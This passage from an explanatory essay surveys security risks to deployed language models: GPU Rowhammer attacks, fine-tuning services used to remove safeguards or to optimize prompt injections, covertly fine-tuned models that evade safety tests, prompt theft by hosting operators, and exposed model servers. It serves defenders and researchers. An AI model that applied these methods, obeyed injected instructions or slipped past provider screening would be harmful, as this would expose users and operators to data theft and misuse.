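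Nvidia advised its customers to switch on error correction, which stores extra bits so the hardware can repair mistakes. On these cards, it can correct one flipped bit in every 16 bytes and detect two. Three flips can look like a different single error, so the hardware may change the wrong bit and continue running. Error correction uses about 6% of the memory and can slow programs by up to 10%, and *GPUBreach* found two cloud companies that left it off by default.

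Error correction stopped the early attacks because they produced so few flips. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, produced far more by concentrating on the rows next to the target. Their paper compares results on the same type of card with error correction off:

| Attack | Flips per gigabyte | Does error correction stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Yes |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Yes |
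| GDDRHammer, by another team | 758 | Yes |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | No |

With error correction on, GPUThor caused about one uncorrectable error an hour. Each error stops every program on the card until someone resets the card. The researchers also took control of the host computer, after spending about four days finding suitable bits. They could test this only on their own A6000, because the cloud company that supplied the other three types of card didn't let them switch error correction on.

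Tom's Hardware reports that researchers tested 25 GPUs with GDDR6 memory for GDDRHammer and a similar attack, GeForge, and found bit flips in most of them. According to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, a complete fix would need new hardware. For existing cards, Nvidia recommends using error correction and restricting which parts of the host's memory the GPU can reach, and the researchers advise against sharing a card between customers who don't trust each other.

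The largest language models usually run on accelerators with HBM, a different type of memory. GPUThor caused no bit flips on the HBM cards the researchers tried, or on those with GDDR6X or newer GDDR6 memory. This may only mean that their access patterns don't suit those chips, since *GPUHammer* cites laboratory tests that caused flips in an older version of HBM.

The attacker also has to run their own program on the GPU. Someone who only sends prompts to a chatbot can't do that, and neither can another cloud customer if the provider reserves whole machines for its own models. Smaller companies that run models on shared workstation cards are most clearly at risk.

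### Fine-tuning services

Fine-tuning services let customers change weights with the provider's permission. The customer supplies the training examples and can usually choose the number of passes over them, and sometimes the learning rate. Customers normally can't download the resulting model and have to use it through the API.

Keeping a full copy of the model for every customer would be expensive, so providers can train a small add-on instead. One common method, LoRA, leaves a large weight matrix as it is and adds the product of two narrow ones. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, while two narrow matrices of 4,096 × 8 and 8 × 4,096 have 65,536 in total, or about 0.4% as many. One customer's version can behave very differently from another's even though they share most of their weights.

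Services often report the training loss so that customers can see whether training is working. For a language model, the loss is usually the same negative log-probability used in distillation, averaged over the answer's tokens. If the loss on a four-token answer is 0.5, the model gives the whole answer a probability of *e*^(−0.5 × 4), or about 14%. A provider that hides log-probabilities in its ordinary API may therefore reveal similar information through its training reports.

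Labunets and colleagues (2025) exploited this in *Fun-tuning*. They made the learning rate so small that training barely changed the model, and used the reported losses to measure how close each candidate prompt injection was to working. The resulting injections succeeded 65% to 82% of the time against two Gemini models, which are now several generations old. Google could block the method by hiding the losses or limiting the learning rate, but honest developers also use the losses and adjust the learning rate.

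Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found that training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, made it comply with many requests it had refused. Training on ordinary, harmless data also weakened its safeguards, though less, so a customer can make a model less safe by accident.

Providers can screen the fine-tuning examples and test the finished model, but neither check is dependable. In *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (2024), Halawi and colleagues built training data in which each example looked harmless on its own. The resulting version of GPT-4 followed 99% of harmful instructions written in a disguised form but behaved normally otherwise, so standard safety tests missed the change.

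These tests used older models, and providers have had time to improve their checks. A provider can also filter a fine-tuned version's answers, read its logs and delete the version, which it cannot do with a copy of the weights that someone has taken. Other customers continue to use the original model, so a careless training run mainly puts at risk the users of the product built on the fine-tuned version.

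## How the deployment setting determines what is exposed

Where a model runs determines which of the attacks described so far an outsider can attempt. Suppose a developer trains a language model with 7 billion weights, and the online shop wants to use it. It could do so in six settings:

- Public API: the developer runs the model, and the shop's chatbot sends it customers' questions.
- Agent with tools: the shop uses the same API, but the model can also read the shop's email and issue refunds.
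- Private cloud: the shop licenses a copy of the weights and runs it for its staff on machines it rents from a cloud company.
- Self-hosted server: the shop runs the licensed copy for its staff on its own computer.
- Phone: the shop puts the model inside its app. A model inside a camera or a car would be in a similar position.
- Open-weight download: the developer publishes the weights, and the shop is one of many users.

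The developer has the original weights in every setting, so the table lists who else has a copy.

| Setting | Who else has the weights? | Who writes the context? | Who shares the hardware? | Who can update or withdraw the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public API | Nobody | The shop and its customers | The developer's other customers | The developer |
| Agent with tools | Nobody | The shop, its customers and anyone who emails the shop | The developer's other customers | The developer |
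| Private cloud | The shop and, in practice, the cloud company | Staff, and the authors of documents they use | Nobody, if the shop rents whole machines | The shop |
| Self-hosted server | The shop | Staff, and the authors of documents they use | The shop's other programs | The shop |
| Phone | Everyone with the app | The phone's owner, and the authors of content the app reads | Other apps | The shop, on phones that install its updates |
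| Open-weight download | Anyone | Whoever runs a copy, and their users | Depends on where each copy runs | Each holder, for their own copy |

These differences change which attacks are worth attempting.

| Setting | Main attacks it allows | Attacks that become pointless or impractical |
|---|---|---|
| Public API | Copying the model's behaviour, timing shared caches, reading packet sizes | Measuring the chip's power use |
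| Agent with tools | The same, plus injected instructions that trigger actions | Measuring the chip's power use |
| Private cloud | Copying of weights, prompts or caches by the operator or an intruder | Strangers' queries, cache timing by other customers |
| Self-hosted server | Theft of the weight file, use by strangers if the server is open to the internet | Spying by a cloud company, cache timing by other customers |
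| Phone | Copying the model file, computing exact gradients, measuring power use | Extracting weights through queries, reading packet sizes |
| Open-weight download | Computing exact gradients, retraining the model to remove its safeguards | Stealing or extracting the weights |

The agent and the chatbot use the same API and the same weights, but the agent is much more exposed. Strangers write part of its context, and it can act on what they wrote. Someone who attacks it by email doesn't need an account, so the developer can't ban them. Moving the model to the shop's own server wouldn't help, because the agent would still read the same emails.

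A phone is one of the least private deployment settings for a model's weights. Estimating the hidden dimension of a model with billions of weights through a restrictive API could cost over $200,000, but anyone who extracts the model file from an app can look it up there. Running the model on the phone also keeps customers' questions away from the developer, the shop and the network, which makes it one of the most private settings for users.

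To fit the model on a phone, the shop would probably compress it, which creates another risk. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes research on models that misbehave only after they are compressed. If the shop tested only the uncompressed version, it could miss the problem.

Publishing the weights still leaves some things secret. If the shop runs a public model on a secure server, outsiders can't see its system prompt, its customers' questions or its caches. But they can practise attacks on an exact copy of the model. This is hard to prevent by hiding which model the shop uses. Zhou and colleagues cite a method, LLMmap, that told 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy after eight exchanges.

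### Trust in the operator

A private cloud stops strangers from querying the model, but the business deploying it has to trust the cloud provider. Unless trusted hardware prevents it, the provider can read the weights, prompts and caches while the model is running. The business also relies on the provider to notice intruders.

Recent evidence about operators comes from shared hosting services, not private clouds. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes an experiment in which the security company Dragos sent out about two million prompts containing unique links and login details. Any use of these links or logins would show that someone had read the prompt containing them.

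Dragos found that intruders had been stealing data from three hosting companies, in one case since mid-July, and none of the companies knew until Dragos told them. *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that some of the stolen prompts had a "Zero Data Retention" setting, which is supposed to stop the provider from storing them. In the largest breach, the thieves also had requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so they were probably copying traffic as it arrived, which a promise not to store prompts doesn't prevent.

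In other cases, the operator itself read the prompts. Sellers on a marketplace for AI computing offered low prices and recorded what customers sent. A Chinese AI developer, which Dragos did not name, opened links from more than half of the test prompts sent to its models. The same thing happened when Dragos sent prompts to American companies that host those models, so switching hosts did not keep the prompts from the developer.

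The experiment can only detect people who use what they find, so it can't show that the other providers kept prompts private. It also doesn't measure how often prompts leak from private clouds, whose operators may have stricter controls.

Customers also have to trust the operator's bills. Some services charge for reasoning tokens that customers can't see. Zhou and colleagues cite research showing that these often outnumber the tokens in the answer by more than ten to one, so a dishonest operator could add a large amount to a bill without the customer noticing.

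### Model servers open to the internet

If the shop ran its own server, it wouldn't need to trust a cloud company, but it would have to secure the server itself. Many people run open-weight models with the program Ollama. By default, it accepts connections only from the same computer, and its local interface requires no login. If the owner opens that interface to the internet, anyone can use the models, copy them or add new ones, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*.

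Counts of open servers vary widely because researchers count different things. In September 2025, the security team Cisco Talos found 1,139 open Ollama servers through Shodan, a search engine for devices on the internet. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, by the blogger insecurestack, reports over 25,000 from the same search in April 2026. Some of the increase probably came from better indexing by Shodan.

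SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* gives a much larger figure, 175,108, but it counts every Ollama host that appeared at any time during 293 days of scanning. Of these, 36% appeared only once, and a core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the observations. Some apparent servers may also be decoys that security teams use to study attackers. In a separate analysis, *Ollama Drama*, Censys found over half of the open hosts in a single Amazon network and suspected that many were decoys because they offered so many unrelated services.

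Some scans include software that doesn't run models. Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted 267,915 servers exposing AI-related software in July 2026, 63% more than nine months earlier (Hinton, 2026, *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers*). The largest group, 113,926 servers, ran n8n, which connects AI models to other services and stores the login details for them. Censys notes that an exposed server isn't necessarily vulnerable. Another scan, by the privacy company Mysterium VPN, found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of which had a web login (Paganini, 2026, *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*).

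A scan by the security company Rapid7 gives the best evidence that strangers use these servers. On November 10, 2026, Rapid7 examined the model lists of 7,675 open Ollama servers and found signs of outside access on 4,209 (54.8%), according to Cornelißen. On 1,817 servers, someone had loaded a model from a bare IP address, and on 3,091, the lists contained names that looked like markers. These traces show that strangers could change what was on the servers, but they are weaker evidence of what the strangers wanted.

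A stranger who finds the shop's server could use the model at the shop's expense or interfere with the version that its staff use. The harm could be much worse if the model has access to tools. SentinelLABS reports that 48% of the hosts it found advertised support for tools, but this means only that the model can request them, and the owner may not have connected any.

Keeping the server off the internet reduces the risk but may not remove it. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) describes a weakness in one way of running Ollama on Windows with Nvidia's NemoClaw software. If the owner visited a malicious web page, the page could reach the local model through the owner's browser and plant lasting instructions.

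### What researchers have studied

Zhou and colleagues divide a hosted model into five layers: the supply of the model, the system that runs it, the interface, the assembly of the context and the use of the output. They also define five trust boundaries between people who may not trust each other. Applying them to the six settings shows which boundaries the shop can remove by moving the model.

| Trust boundary | Where it disappears |
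|---|---|
| Between the user and the model's interface | Where the user has the weights |
| Between customers who share a machine | Where one customer has the whole machine |
| Between the developer's instructions, the user's text and outside content | Nowhere |
| Between the customer and the provider | Where the customer runs the model |
| Between the provider and its suppliers of data, models and software | Nowhere |

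Two of the boundaries remain in every setting, so no choice of setting protects a model from malicious text in its context or from a compromised supplier. On the supplier risk, Zhou and colleagues cite a scan of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, that found 91 malicious models and nine malicious scripts for loading data, all of which ran hidden code when loaded.

Of the 120 studies the paper examines, 53 (44.2%) concern the integrity of model behaviour, which includes resistance to jailbreaks and prompt injection. Researchers used a production service in 45 of the 70 attack and measurement studies (64.3%), but in only 15 of the 50 defense studies (30.0%). Access may explain part of this gap, because anyone with an account can test an attack on a commercial service, but only the provider can install 30 of the 50 defenses.

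Only seven studies covered more than one layer, and none tested how defenses at different layers work together. This makes it hard to compare deployment settings, because moving a model from one setting to another changes several layers at once. For example, a private cloud with trusted hardware might still leak information through a cache that its users share.

These percentages describe only the sample. Zhou and colleagues searched for work published up to June 2026 and favoured leading conferences. They found some studies by following citations, which tends to miss recent papers, and their sample contains 55 studies from 2024 but only 28 from 2025. They also left out many studies of model behaviour, so the true share of such studies is probably higher than 44.2%. One researcher classified all the studies, and a second independently classified 30 of them as a check.

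The paper also leaves out attacks that modify open weights, along with hardware security unrelated to running models as a service, so it is much more informative about APIs than about phones or open-weight downloads. A count of studies measures researchers' attention, which may not match the danger.

An older survey suggests that researchers often assume attackers have more access than they really do. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 271 people who worked on AI systems in industry, including about whether outsiders could reach the data, the model and its outputs. Companies generally either let outsiders query the model and see its outputs or gave them no access. All six types of attack in the survey were relevant to some real systems, but researchers studying black-box evasion and model stealing often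 assumed that attackers could make an impractically large number of queries.

The survey relied on volunteers recruited through personal contacts, social media and online communities, and 70 participants answered only some of the questions. It excluded people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about today's language-model services. The distillation campaigns against Claude, which involved millions of exchanges, show that some attackers can now send very large numbers of queries.

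Smith and Ingram, of the American research laboratory Sandia, make the related criticism that attacking the software and machines around a model is often more practical than computing gradients, if the attacker can get into the system. The scans of open servers support this, since anyone who finds such a server can use its models without knowing any machine learning.

### Whether hiding the weights makes a model secure

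Without a model's weights, an attacker can't compute exact gradients, retrain the model freely or try out attacks in private. A developer might therefore choose the public API, believing that secret weights make the model secure. Secrecy would stop every serious attack if all such attacks required at least one of these three abilities and nobody stole the weights.

Many serious attacks require no knowledge of a model's weights, including injecting instructions, copying the model's behaviour and timing its caches. A model's outputs also leak some information about its weights, so the weights are not completely secret, but withholding them may still be useful.

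An attacker can also develop attacks on a surrogate, a model that stands in for the target. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2023 study that optimized text to make open-weight models comply with harmful requests. The same text worked on GPT-3.5 86.6% of the time and on GPT-4 46.9% of the time. Both models are now very old, and the more recent prompt injection competition showed that attacks developed on an open-weight model can fail completely against a well-defended closed one.

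A surrogate's value also depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. A more capable surrogate may be more useful for preparing attacks, but two models with similar abilities can still fail on different inputs. A small gap matters more if the attacker only wants a capable model to misuse, because they can wait for a comparable open-weight model.

Hiding the weights also makes it harder for honest outsiders to check a model. In mid-2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that hosted Meta's Llama models. According to Zhou and colleagues, the answers from 11 of them differed statistically from those generated with Meta's released weights. This test was possible because those weights were public. Customers of a closed model can only compare its answers with its earlier ones, which may reveal a change but can't confirm which model is running.

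The audit shows that public weights help customers check what they are paying for, but not that outside scrutiny makes open-weight models harder to attack. A developer could also let selected auditors examine a model fully without publishing it, although everyone else would then have to trust those auditors.

Supporters of secrecy can accept these objections and still argue that secrecy makes attacks harder. The evidence is strong when the attacker wants the weights, since extracting even a small network can take billions of queries. It is weaker for prompt injection, where a well-written email may be enough to carry out the attack.

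Secrecy also lets the provider monitor how people use the model. SentinelLABS points out that providers of hosted models can detect abuse and cut off users, whereas the developer of a downloadable model mostly can't. Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports of distillation campaigns show that monitoring sometimes works, but they cover only the campaigns the companies noticed. Monitoring also requires the provider to examine customers' prompts, and any prompts it stores could attract thieves.

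Finally, because the provider holds the weights, it can withdraw a model with a dangerous flaw or replace it for every customer at once. This protects only against people who access the model through the provider, since a stolen copy would keep working.

Keeping weights secret adds more security for some models than for others. SentinelLABS found that models with 8 to 14 billion weights were the most common size on open servers, and smaller ones were nearly as common, so an attacker can easily find a model similar to the shop's 7-billion-weight one. Keeping that model's weights secret might protect the developer's income, but it would add fairly little security. The developer of a leading model gains more from secrecy, as long as attackers can't download an equally capable one.
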